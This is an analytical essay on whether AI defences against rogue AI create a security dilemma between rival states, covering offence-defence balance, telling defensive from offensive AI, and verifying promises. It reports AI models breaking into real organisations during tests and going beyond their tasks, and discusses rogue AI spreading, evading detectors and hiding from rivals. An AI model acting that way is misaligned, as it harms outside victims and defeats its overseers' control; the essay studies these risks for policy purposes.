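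In biology the attacker's advantage looks larger. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a pathogen spreads by itself, while cures take a long time to develop and many viruses still have none. Bengio and colleagues report that one AI model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. It is unclear how much this adds to the danger, because an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill. The defences they mention include cleaner indoor air, drugs that work against many viruses, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Air filters in A's schools would not threaten B, but a secret vaccine might, because it could protect A's own people from a biological weapon that A used against B.

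### Missile defence and the treaty of 1972

Nuclear strategists faced the same difficulty in the 1960s. Each superpower felt safe from attack because it could retaliate, and a shield against missiles threatened that ability. Suppose B has 1,000 warheads and A has a shield that can stop 100. If B attacks first, 900 get through and the shield is nearly useless. But if A attacks first and destroys 900 of B's warheads on the ground, the shield can stop the remaining 100. So B has reason to fear even a shield that could not protect A from a first strike, and to build more missiles.

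The Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin at first resisted this reasoning. When American leaders proposed limiting missile defences in 1967, he objected that such systems save lives. Five years later the two countries agreed to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles by signing the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two sites with a hundred interceptors at each.

The United States left the treaty in 2002. President George W. Bush said that it prevented the country from protecting itself against terrorists and "rogue states". Russia was not one of those states, but it was still alarmed. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon writes that worries about American missile defence and the withdrawal appear to have contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could carry a warhead across an ocean, bypassing missile defences.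 A's defence against rogue AI could alarm B in the same way if it also weakened B's ability to retaliate.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, applies this reasoning to AI. A state that tries to dominate the world with superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it is finished. They could blackmail insiders, corrupt the training process, cut the power or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists.

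The standoff lasts only while sabotage stays possible, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to improve their ability to carry out cyberattacks on AI projects and to reach understandings against fortifying large data centres. They warn that even a rumour of fortification could make rivals fear a bid for dominance. This reverses the usual view that defences reassure rivals and the ability to attack threatens them. Here, B's ability to break into A's data centres helps keep the peace, and A endangers that peace by locking B out.

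Karl Mueller gives nearly the opposite advice in the RAND collection. He counts hardening and concealing AI facilities among the ways to avert an attack, because a rival is less likely to strike if it expects to fail. Both views can be right, since finished defences may discourage an attack, but building them gives rivals a reason to strike while they still can. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that putting a large data centre underground takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, so the dangerous period could last for years.

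Better software may weaken the standoff without anyone intending it. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a spy can get into most AI companies through an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack. Apple was among the first to receive Mythos and has strong commercial reasons to repair such flaws. Hendrycks and colleagues also want AI companies to protect their models better against terrorists. They could reply that security good enough to stop a terrorist would not stop a major state, but when AI can find flaws easily, it is harder to keep terrorists out while leaving states a way in. B might see that it was losing its means of sabotage and conclude that A was preparing for something.

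A's government can avoid part of this problem by choosing what to harden. Stronger protection for hospitals, water systems and personal phones does little to shelter a secret AI project. The problem is worst for the data centres that train the most powerful models, which are also where a rogue AI is most likely to come from. Defences that kept B's saboteurs out of a data centre would also help to hide a rogue AI that had taken control of it from the inside.

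*AI Security Priorities* (2026) says American plans for deterring attacks on AI assets should manage the security dilemma, but mainly through careful public messages. Such messages would not change what a fortified data centre lets its owner do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks for stronger commitments that would reassure rivals even if the United States gained a decisive lead. It concludes that these commitments could work well on rivals who are unsure what America would do. Rivals who are already certain that America would win and then dominate them would be much harder to reassure.

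### Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

Fearon thinks nuclear weapons would still protect rivals from whoever won the race, which would give them less reason to sabotage each other's projects. He argues that the winner could not reliably destroy a rival's weapons on the ground. It would then have to stop almost all of them from reaching their targets.

Even a perfect missile shield might not protect an attacker from retaliation. Fearon suggests that the rival could release uncrewed submarines near ports or hide small nuclear devices in the attacker's cities in advance, as smugglers already move large quantities of drugs. Missiles can also change course at random, and no AI can predict a random choice. Nobody could test the shield against a real attack, so its owner would have to risk its cities on thousands of parts working the first time. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's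 population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons limit how much a state can lose by holding back while its rival arms. The rival might ruin its power grid but could not safely conquer it. In the table, *x* might fall to 0 but would be less likely to fall to −4. This weakens the case for both sabotage and racing, as Fearon intends.

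But the protection covers less than A and B would want. B would hardly risk a nuclear war because A's defender had deleted files in one of B's data centres. Companies and most countries have no nuclear weapons. Keeping retaliation certain may also require new weapons. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* recommends that the United States prepare a wide variety of ways to strike back, in case AI finds a weakness in the existing ones, and admits that this could start a destabilising arms race. States might instead want guarantees that nobody's AI will undermine their nuclear deterrents, an idea in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), but they would need a way to verify those guarantees.

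### Doubts about the balance itself

Some scholars doubt that the offence-defence balance exists. One common definition is the amount an attacker must spend to overcome each dollar of defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. If $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, $6 million may not overcome $2 million. Whether AI favours attack also depends on who is attacking whom and what they want. A's defender might find it easy to steal B's documents, difficult to shut down B's power grid and impossible to delete every copy of a rogue.

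Others, such as the writer Maxwell Tabarrok, think the balance seldom changes. He pointed to a graph of deaths in conflict over several centuries, which shows no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, replied that deaths do not measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, made it nearly impossible to defend a city, but they have killed nobody in war since 1945 because governments have been afraid to use them. The graph is some reason to doubt that each new weapon will bring disaster, but it cannot show whether AI will make B easier to attack.

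A third group agrees that the balance changes but doesn't think a shift towards defence always helps. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, presents a model in which states are best off when defence is much easier than attack, because they need few arms to keep the peace. They are worst off when attack has a moderate advantage, because they pay for large forces and fight large wars. When attack is very easy, wars are likely but shorter and cheaper. A partial improvement in defence could therefore leave states worse off. This result applies better to wars over territory than to a fight with a rogue AI, which might not end in a quick victory for anyone.

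Fearon adds that easy attacks on computers could make leaders more cautious. If A and B have both broken into each other's military networks, neither can be sure that its own weapons will work, and both may hesitate to start a war. He calls this at most a mild force for peace. It would also help little against a rogue, because A could not be sure of its defender either.

The essay *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* criticises people who hope to make the world safe by speeding up defensive technology. It argues that technologies have no inherent offence-defence balance, that missile defences can be very destabilising, and that peace comes more from statecraft than from invention. It makes a partial exception for AI and biotechnology, where it considers some defensive work very promising if done carefully.

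The two-owner example shows how far this criticism applies. A restrains at all three values of *x* if it is 90 per cent sure that B will restrain, and arms at all three if it puts the chance at 20 per cent, so better hardening doesn't change its choice in either case. Hardening changes the decision only for owners whose confidence is somewhere in between, and diplomacy is one way to bring owners into that range.

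## Whether defensive AI can be told apart from offensive AI

Better hardening lets an owner hold back even if it has little trust in its rivals. Distinguishability, the other variable in Jervis's model, affects how much it can trust them. If B could see that A's defensive AI was useless for attack, B would not have to guess at A's motives.

### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds. Applied to owners of defenders, they look like this:

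| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders look like weapons** | "Doubly dangerous". Owners who want only safety still need reach, and their rivals take it for preparation to attack. | The security dilemma remains, but hardening offsets most of what a rival gains. Owners can be safe without matching each other. |
| **Defenders look different from weapons** | No security dilemma, but attacks can succeed. Peaceful owners can recognise each other, and reach is a warning sign. | "Doubly stable". Owners harden their systems, and few have a reason to want reach. |

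Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world, because its leaders believed attack had a big advantage and saw little difference between preparing to attack and preparing to defend. In most other periods defence was easier, but the armies that defended a country could also invade its neighbours. When defence is easier, a state can answer a rival's new weapons with fewer of its own, so arms races tend to die down.

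Jervis thought that a clear difference between defensive and offensive weapons would come close to abolishing the security dilemma, while strong defences would only weaken it. Owners could then agree to ban only reach, and anyone who built it anyway would alert the others. But he allowed that a peaceful state might still want offensive weapons if defence cost too much, or if it had to retake ground lost early in a war. An owner that wants to remove a rogue AI from foreign machines is in a similar position, so some peaceful owners might want reach even if everyone could recognise it as offensive.

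### Capability, deployment and intent

Diplomats spent much of the disarmament talks between the world wars arguing about which weapons were offensive. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said it depended on "which end of it you are looking at". John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that even without a sharp line between offensive and defensive weapons, practical people could see that some were clearly one or the other.

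Telling defensive AI apart from offensive AI involves three questions. Can a system be capable of defence but not attack? Can outsiders see how its owner has deployed it? Can they infer what the owner intends?

Even if the same technology serves both purposes, outsiders may be able to see which purpose an owner has chosen. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, gives the example of long-range rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and nuclear missiles. When the superpowers tried to negotiate a missile freeze in 1964, the United States wanted to inspect both civilian and military launch sites, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites. American intelligence could tell them apart,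 so the United States stopped demanding inspections and the two countries agreed on limits.

*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that most AI is neutral between attack and defence, and that its orientation comes from how people develop, deploy and control it. If this is right, B should worry less about what A's system could do than about what A has set it up to do. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but they can't show B what permissions A has given its defensive AI. A could also expand those permissions in an afternoon, for example by giving the system access to new networks, whereas a silo takes months or years to build.

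Intent can remain unclear even when a weapon is plainly defensive. Hitler also built forts, and in 1936 his foreign minister said that once they were finished and the countries of central Europe realised that France could not enter Germany, those countries would feel very differently about their foreign policies.

The quantity of a state's weapons sometimes reveals more about its intentions than their type does. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Germany was arming for defence. Chamberlain answered that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. B would find it hard to reason this way about A's defenders, because nobody knows how much force it would take to beat a rogue AI, so A could justify almost any number of them.

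### Four things a defender might do

The answers depend on the task.

| Task | Capability without the ability to attack? | Can outsiders see the deployment? | What can they infer about intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing one's own software | Hardly | Only the repairs that the owner publishes | Publishing repairs suggests defence |
| Watching one's own network | Largely | Seldom, but they have little need to | Little reason for alarm |
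| Tracing a rogue across borders | Only if other owners supply the records | Yes, if the tracer asks for help | Without a request, it looks like spying |
| Disabling a rogue on foreign machines | No | Often only afterwards | Without permission, it looks like an attack |

A's defensive AI has to find a flaw in a program before it can repair it, and B may well run the same program with the same flaw. A can tell the program's maker, so that everyone gets the repair, or keep the flaw secret and use it against B later. B can count the repairs A publishes but can't tell how many flaws A has kept secret.

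A defender must know what an attack looks like to watch a network, but a program that can only read A's own records cannot break into B's systems. Military experts at one of the interwar conferences classed weapons that could not move under their own power as purely defensive, and a monitoring program with no access beyond its owner's network is about the closest software equivalent. If a general-purpose model does the monitoring, it will have other skills as well, so whether it stays harmless to B depends on what A lets it connect to.

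A defensive AI can become harder to tell apart from an offensive one partway through tracing a rogue AI. Country A's defender follows the rogue from server to server until the trail leads to a machine in country B. If A asks the machine's owner for its records, B's government has nothing to mistake for an attack, but a defender that breaks in to read them is doing what a spy would do.

To disable the rogue AI in B without B's permission, A needs the same access it would need for sabotage. This access depends on surprise whenever it relies on flaws that B does not know about, and Jervis observed that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

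The task is much less alarming if B permits it. B could let A's defender in for a limited time, or A could describe the rogue so that B's own defender could delete it. Whether a task is alarming therefore depends mainly on whether the owner of the machines has agreed to it. This is useful to B because it knows whether it invited A's defender, even if it doesn't understand that defender.

### The hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro

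In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published a rare measurement of how far a developer can separate the ability to attack from other skills. Moonshot was about to release the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, the files that let anyone run and modify it. To limit misuse, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training but kept general programming tasks. It also tested a version trained with that material left in.

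According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. The version without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5 per cent, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent. The cuts therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57.2-point gain, or about a sixth.

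Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot did not deliberately train the model to hack. The model's ability to exploit flaws rose steadily as the company scaled up its later training, helped by security material in the training data. Removing that material left most of the ability intact, so either general programming skill is nearly enough for an attacker or the filter missed a lot. Either possibility would make it harder to build a capable defender that could not attack.

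The cuts may hinder attackers more than the scores suggest, because they doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. If an attack required ten such tasks in a row, each with the same independent chance of success, the version without the cuts would complete it 37 per cent of the time and the released model only 12 per cent. The gap would be smaller if the attacker could retry failed steps. The test measured only the model's ability to attack. If the model became worse at repairing software by the same amount, Moonshot made it weaker without making it more defensive.

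A rival government can download the released model and test it, which is more than it can do with most AI systems. But it would learn little from this about what Moonshot or the Chinese government could use, because the more dangerous version exists too. Others could also train the released model on the material that Moonshot left out.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that China's draft export rules would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software, but only restrict exports of AI tools for finding flaws. Tools that find flaws can be used for defence. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, argues that open models help more organisations secure their software, including old systems that get little attention. The distinction in the draft rules may work for specialised tools, but a single general-purpose model can both find flaws and generate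 malicious software.

### Break-ins during tests

Several AI models broke into the systems of real organisations in 2026 while their developers were testing them. Anthropic disclosed three such cases on 30 July and later found a fourth from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Google's models entered three companies' systems during tests, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). One of Meta's models also broke into another company, only days before Mark Zuckerberg published his case for giving everyone a powerful agent, as Chan and Ortutay point out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*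 (2026).

Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that two of the first three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered did not know until Anthropic told them. They could infer nothing about intent because they had not noticed the intrusions.

A victim who did notice would have seen an intruder trying as hard as it could to break in, as the testers had asked. The victim would have understood what the model was doing but misjudged what Anthropic wanted. The innocent explanation was in Anthropic's test records, so at first the victim would have had to trust the account of the company whose model had broken in.

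Anthropic did not know either until OpenAI disclosed a similar incident and Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own records. That search missed the fourth case, and Anthropic has since searched about 481 million records. If A's government denied that its defender had broken into a hospital in B, the denial might be sincere but wrong.

The owner's intent also does not fully explain what the models did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes their behavior partly to the company's own security failure and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. A defensive AI with the same faults could go further into B's networks than A had ordered. B would then be wrong to assume that everything the AI did was A's policy, or that A's good intentions made B safe.

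A British case would have been even easier to misread. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with the model's safeguards off and its internet access deliberately on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Suppose a foreign victim had traced this activity to the institute before its report came out. The victim would have known that a government had turned off a powerful model's usual safeguards and given it internet access, and that the model had interfered with outsiders. These facts would have pointed to an attack by the British state, which had not ordered one.

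How B should react to a break-in depends on how often innocent owners cause them. Suppose B thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that A is peaceful. It expects a hostile A to break into its systems in a given year with a probability of 0.6, and a peaceful A to do so by accident with a probability of 0.05. If B then finds that A has broken in, the probability that A is peaceful falls to

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 25 per cent.

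If accidents were so common that even a peaceful A would cause a break-in with a probability of 0.4, B's confidence that A is peaceful would fall only to 73 per cent. In the original example of two owners, B holds back as long as it thinks A is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose peaceful owners hold back and hostile ones arm. Then B would arm after a break-in if accidents were rare, but not if they were common.

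When accidents are frequent, any one of them is less likely to start an arms race. But they also help a real attacker, who can claim that a break-in was a test that went wrong.

### What other dual-use technologies suggest

Governments have faced similar problems with many other technologies. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 kinds of weapons and weapon platforms, some of them in more than one period, to find out when states agree on limits. They use "distinguishability" to mean how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely.

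Vaynman and Volpe add a second variable, integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. The wider the use, the more an inspector might learn about other things. An inspector checking that a drone factory makes no armed drones may also discover commercial secrets or weaknesses in the country's other drones. Vaynman and Volpe say a technology is in a "dead zone" when it has many uses that outsiders cannot tell apart, because rivals then need close inspections but would reveal too much by allowing them.

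Their 29 cases show how often states reached an agreement:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | 2 of 2, such as long-range rockets after 1970 | 16 of 16, such as warships and aircraft |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | 3 of 6, such as nuclear technology | 1 of 5, such as cyber weapons and recent drones |

States reached some agreement in all 18 cases where outsiders could tell the uses apart, although in three of them the winners of a war imposed it on the losers. They did so in only four of the other 11. The one agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no procedure for checking compliance. There are few cases, and politics also affects whether rivals reach a deal, but distinguishability seems to have mattered more than integration.

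The closest parallel to A's defender is a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it. By the 1970s, such a craft could also sabotage the satellite. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. American negotiators said they would never use the Shuttle as a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviet side to verify this. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal so much about American space systems that the risk might be unacceptable.

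Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI unless inspectors can examine its inner workings. They think states will refuse such inspections because AI will be part of so many other systems.

Their conclusion is too hopeful for A and B, because B might know for certain that a defender belonged to A's army and still not know whether A meant to use it against rogues or against B. It may also be too gloomy about inspection, because one defender need not have as many uses as AI in general. A could run a system for hunting rogues in a separate facility, away from its other military and commercial systems. The defender would then be more like a nuclear plant, which states also keep separate and have allowed inspectors to examine intrusively. The separation would be incomplete if the defender used the same underlying model as A's banks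 and air force, since an inspector who found a weakness in one would have found it in all of them.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. Owners of defenders could agree that no defender may enter another owner's machines without permission. B could check this by watching its own network, without seeing inside A's defender. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that a state can respond only after the damage has happened. It must also notice the damage, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not. Better monitoring would make the rule easier to enforce without making many rivals feel threatened. But the rule would also protect a rogue AI on any machine whose owner refused to let a defender in.

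### Whether hardening alone would be enough

An optimist can reply that owners should keep their defensive AI within their own systems. If everyone repaired their own software, watched their own networks and removed rogue AIs from their own machines, no defender would need to enter anyone else's systems. With strong enough defences, this would be Jervis's doubly stable world, in which defence has the advantage and can be told apart from offence. Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity would be enough, but that depends on what rogue AI is like.

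Suppose each copy of a rogue AI tries to get onto *m* new machines before someone deletes it, and a share *h* of all machines can keep it out. Each copy then produces *m*(1 − *h*) new ones on average. The outbreak shrinks if this number is below 1, so *h* must be greater than 1 − 1/*m*. If each copy has time for five attempts, more than 80 per cent of machines must keep it out, and if it has time for fifty, more than 98 per cent. Hardening can therefore stop an outbreak without protecting every machine. Faster detection lowers the share that must be protected, because a copy that lasts half as long makes half as many attempts.

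The calculation favors the defenders because it assumes that the rogue picks machines at random, when it would really look for weak ones. It also assumes that someone eventually deletes every copy. If one owner leaves a copy alone, that copy can keep trying to spread for years, and the outbreak will not end no matter how well everyone else protects their machines.

Hardening can therefore eliminate a rogue only if every owner whose machines it occupies is willing and able to remove it. That was the case in the Hugging Face incident, because both companies wanted the agents stopped, but it would not be if a rogue were running on machines in B and B's government hoped to learn from it.

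If the rogue has a safe place to run, hardening has to contain it there. That works only if the rogue does not become far more capable than other systems in the meantime. It must also be unable to do great harm in ways that secure software does not block, such as paying people to act for it or helping someone make a pathogen. And it must not become so useful to its host that the host decides to protect it.

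An AI that needed a large data centre and was bad at long-term planning might meet these conditions. A rogue AI about as capable as the defenders is much less likely to meet them, yet this is the kind that balance-of-power optimists say other AIs would defeat.

Owners can still narrow the gap without reach. If a country is willing to remove a rogue but lacks the skill, A can give it a defender to run on its own machines, as Hugging Face did with a Chinese model. The country would have to trust that A had not hidden anything in the defender. If B refuses to act, A can cut its own networks off from the data centres running the rogue, but this could be expensive and would leave the rogue free to spread elsewhere. This leaves cases in which the host is unwilling or unable to act and the rogue is too dangerous to leave where it is. These may be rare, but they could include the worst outbreaks.

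Jervis suggested that a peaceful state that needed offensive weapons only to regain lost territory might be able to wait until war seemed likely before acquiring them. Similarly, A could keep its defender on its own systems and send it into foreign ones only after an outbreak that nobody else would stop. But a defender that had to find its way into those systems from scratch might arrive too late, so A would be tempted to collect flaws in B's software in advance. B would then have to find out both where A's defender was running and whether A had secretly collected flaws.

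## What owners could verify about each other's defenders

Country A could promise its rival, country B, that A's defensive AI cannot act outside A's own systems. Or A could build a defender with that reach and promise to use it only against rogue AI. B's government would want to check either promise without having to trust A, and checking how A uses its reach is much harder than checking that it has none.

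### Checking for reach and checking its use

If A runs its defender in a building whose cables lead only to A's own power grid, B's inspectors can follow the cables without understanding the AI. But they would also have to make sure that A had no other defender elsewhere. Patell and Guest argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a rival would need to verify both that known systems are harmless and that there are no others. They expect both to be difficult, and say that ruling out hidden systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. Even this tracking would not reveal a list of unrepaired flaws in B's software, which A could keep on a memory stick.

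Even if A is open about its reach, B must still find out how A uses it, and records of the defender's work might not show that. Aarne and Petrie note in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that whether a computation is malicious often depends on what people do with the result. If a log showed that A's defender had studied the software of B's hospitals, B might not be able to tell whether A was hunting a rogue or planning sabotage.

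The two governments might also disagree about which systems count as rogue. Suppose A's defender deletes an AI system in one of B's ministries. A says the system had escaped its owner's control, and B says it was doing its job. If A alone decides which systems are rogue, it can attack almost anything and still claim to have kept its promise.

Better evidence could narrow that disagreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that data centres could keep verifiable records of their computations and use them to prove to foreign governments that an AI had misbehaved. Without proof, those governments might suspect that the claim was a trick to make them too cautious. A could use such records to show B that the copies in B's data centres came from an AI that had escaped from one of A's companies.

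A can change its software as soon as the inspectors leave, whichever promise it makes. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors in an AI data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computations from forbidden ones. Patell and Guest add that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. A would therefore have to show that its defender was harmless on the day of the inspection and that nobody had altered it since.

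### How likely detection must be

Inspections do not have to catch every violation to be useful. Suppose cheating brings an owner a gain *G* if nobody detects it and a loss *L* if somebody does. If the probability of detection is *q*, the owner expects (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL* from cheating. This is no better than keeping the promise when

*q* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 3 and *L* is 1, inspectors must catch at least 75 per cent of violations to deter them. If *L* rises to 9, 25 per cent is enough. Rivals can therefore make up for weak inspections with heavier penalties, as long as they are willing to impose them.

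Occasional visits would be a very weak form of inspection. Suppose B's inspectors come on one random day each month, and A gives its defender forbidden access for one day each month. The chance that the two days coincide is about one in thirty, so the penalty would have to be 29 times the gain to deter A. B would need continuous records, or some way to check afterwards what the defender had done between visits.

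Inspections can also persuade B that A is already keeping its promise. In the original example, B held back only if it thought A was at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose B puts the chance at one half, and an inspection that would catch half of all cheats finds nothing. B's confidence then rises to two-thirds, just enough for it to hold back. If B had started at one-third, the inspection would have to catch three cheats in four for a clean result to raise B's confidence that far.

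Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that verification of an agreement not to build superintelligence could work even if it were far from perfect. They think a race would be so likely to end in war, loss of control or the end of liberal democracy that states have far more to gain from mutual restraint than from racing, which makes their situation a stag hunt. On the reading that fits their argument, their example gives a state a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it alone races, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will.

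The threshold is low only if restraint is ten times as good as a race. That may be a fair estimate for superintelligence, but restraint with defenders is worth less because it leaves some rogues that no one can reach. A and B would therefore need more confidence in each other than Katzke and Futerman's states do, which would require better verification.

### Whether larger violations are easier to detect

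Although attackers need only one success, some computer security experts also speak of an attacker's dilemma, because an intruder has to stay hidden through every stage of an attack and the defender needs to notice only one of them. The same would apply to an owner who secretly broke an agreement. If a violation involves twenty steps, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 64 per cent. Anyone who knows about the violation could also reveal it.

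Aarne and Petrie give an example with computer chips. Suppose states agree to use chips with built-in safeguards, and inspectors take apart one chip in every thousand, chosen at random. Their chance of finding at least one faulty chip rises quickly with the number that the cheating state has tampered with:

| Chips tampered with | Chance that inspectors find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
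| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

A state that wanted to train a forbidden model would have to tamper with many chips and would probably be caught. But Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model from a protected system might take only one tampered chip. A violation involving a defender could take just as little preparation and still do great damage. For example, a changed permission could let the defender into one foreign network.

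At the other extreme, a superintelligence might make even a very large violation hard to detect. It would not need thousands of people who might talk. It could build factories underground or in space, out of rivals' sight, and develop weapons that nobody else would recognise. It could also keep copies of itself in enough places to survive any retaliation. If nobody could punish the cheat, *L* would be zero and only certain detection would deter it. If the cheat would still come out ahead after everyone found out, even certain detection would not deter it.

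How much this matters depends partly on how soon the others notice. Aarne and Petrie model an agreement that is worth 1 to each of two states. If one of them secretly breaks it, a race begins. The winner gets *W* and the loser gets nothing, but with probability *d* the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If the first to cheat would win with probability *v*, cheating does not pay as long as

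*W*(1 − *d*)*v* < 1.

With *W* at 1.5 and *d* at 10 per cent, the agreement is stable if the first state to cheat has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning (*v*). With *W* at 2, the limit falls to 56 per cent. Quick detection keeps *v* close to one half because the other state can join the race almost at once. A superintelligence that stayed hidden for a year could bring *v* close to one. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe for everyone. Most states would rather lose to other people than to a rogue AI, so they would be somewhat more tempted to cheat than the model implies.

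The argument about superintelligence is strongest when one owner is already far ahead. If B has systems almost as good as A's, they can search for A's hidden factories and study its new weapons. Cheating that nobody can detect or punish is therefore mainly a risk when one owner has a runaway lead, which would defeat balance-of-power optimism anyway. But small violations are a problem even when the systems are equal.

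### What inspectors might learn

B could catch more small violations by looking more closely, but A might not want that. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman studied this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Arms are expensive, so rivals should often gain by agreeing to have fewer. As Katzke and Futerman recount, Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals seldom do this because monitoring has to make a state's arming "transparent enough to assure its compliance" without endangering its security. If no level of openness can do both, the rivals may prefer to pay for an arms race.

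In the original example, each owner gets two points more if both restrain than if both arm. If inspections good enough to catch 75 per cent of violations also exposed weaknesses that made A lose 2.5 points, A would prefer the arms race. If heavier penalties meant that inspectors had to catch only 25 per cent, they could see less, and A's loss might fall to half a point, which would make the agreement worth having. Penalties are therefore useful even if nobody cheats, because they let each side keep more of its secrets.

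Inspection may compromise a defender more than it would most weapons. If A's defender enters machines through flaws that their owners do not know about, an inspector who sees a list of those flaws can have them repaired. An inspector who learns how the defender monitors A's networks can also work out which parts it does not monitor. And because the defender is a set of files, an inspector who managed to copy them would have a working defender, whereas someone who inspected a missile would still have to build one.

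A rogue AI, as well as B, might exploit what the inspectors learn. If it broke into their records, it could find out how A's defender recognises rogues and change its behaviour to avoid detection. A and B would therefore have to protect the inspection records from rogue AIs.

Katzke and Futerman apply the trade-off to AI and, like Vaynman and Volpe, think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work. But they think a project to build superintelligence would be easier to monitor, because it needs enormous data centres that satellites can see. If a state kept those data centres apart from the computers its armed forces use, inspectors could check them and learn little else. Katzke and Futerman recognise that monitoring would be harder if developers could spread the training over many smaller sites or needed far less computing power.

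A defender is more like AI in general than like a superintelligence project. Its owner can extend its reach without constructing anything new. Satellites could help B estimate A's computing power, which limits how many defenders A can run at once, but they wouldn't show B what those defenders are doing.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic faced a similar trade-off in 2026 when it let outside evaluators study how far AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company could redact any non-public information, and it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without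 revealing what they hid.

The access was still valuable. Anthropic also showed METR a private version of its August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report alone would have had much less basis for questioning Anthropic on this point.

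A and B could use an intermediary in the same way. Inspectors could see everything in A's facility and tell B only whether A was keeping its promise. A would expose its secrets to a few inspectors instead of to B's government, but B would have to trust the inspectors about evidence it could not see, even though they might be wrong or secretly work for A. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. So even inspectors with full access may reach a judgement that a suspicious government can reject.

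Anthropic had invited METR in and was protecting commercial secrets. A government would have more to hide from a military rival and more reason to mislead the inspectors. If even a willing company withholds most of the best evidence from publication, A is unlikely to show B the inner workings of its defender.

### Chips and proofs that could do the checking

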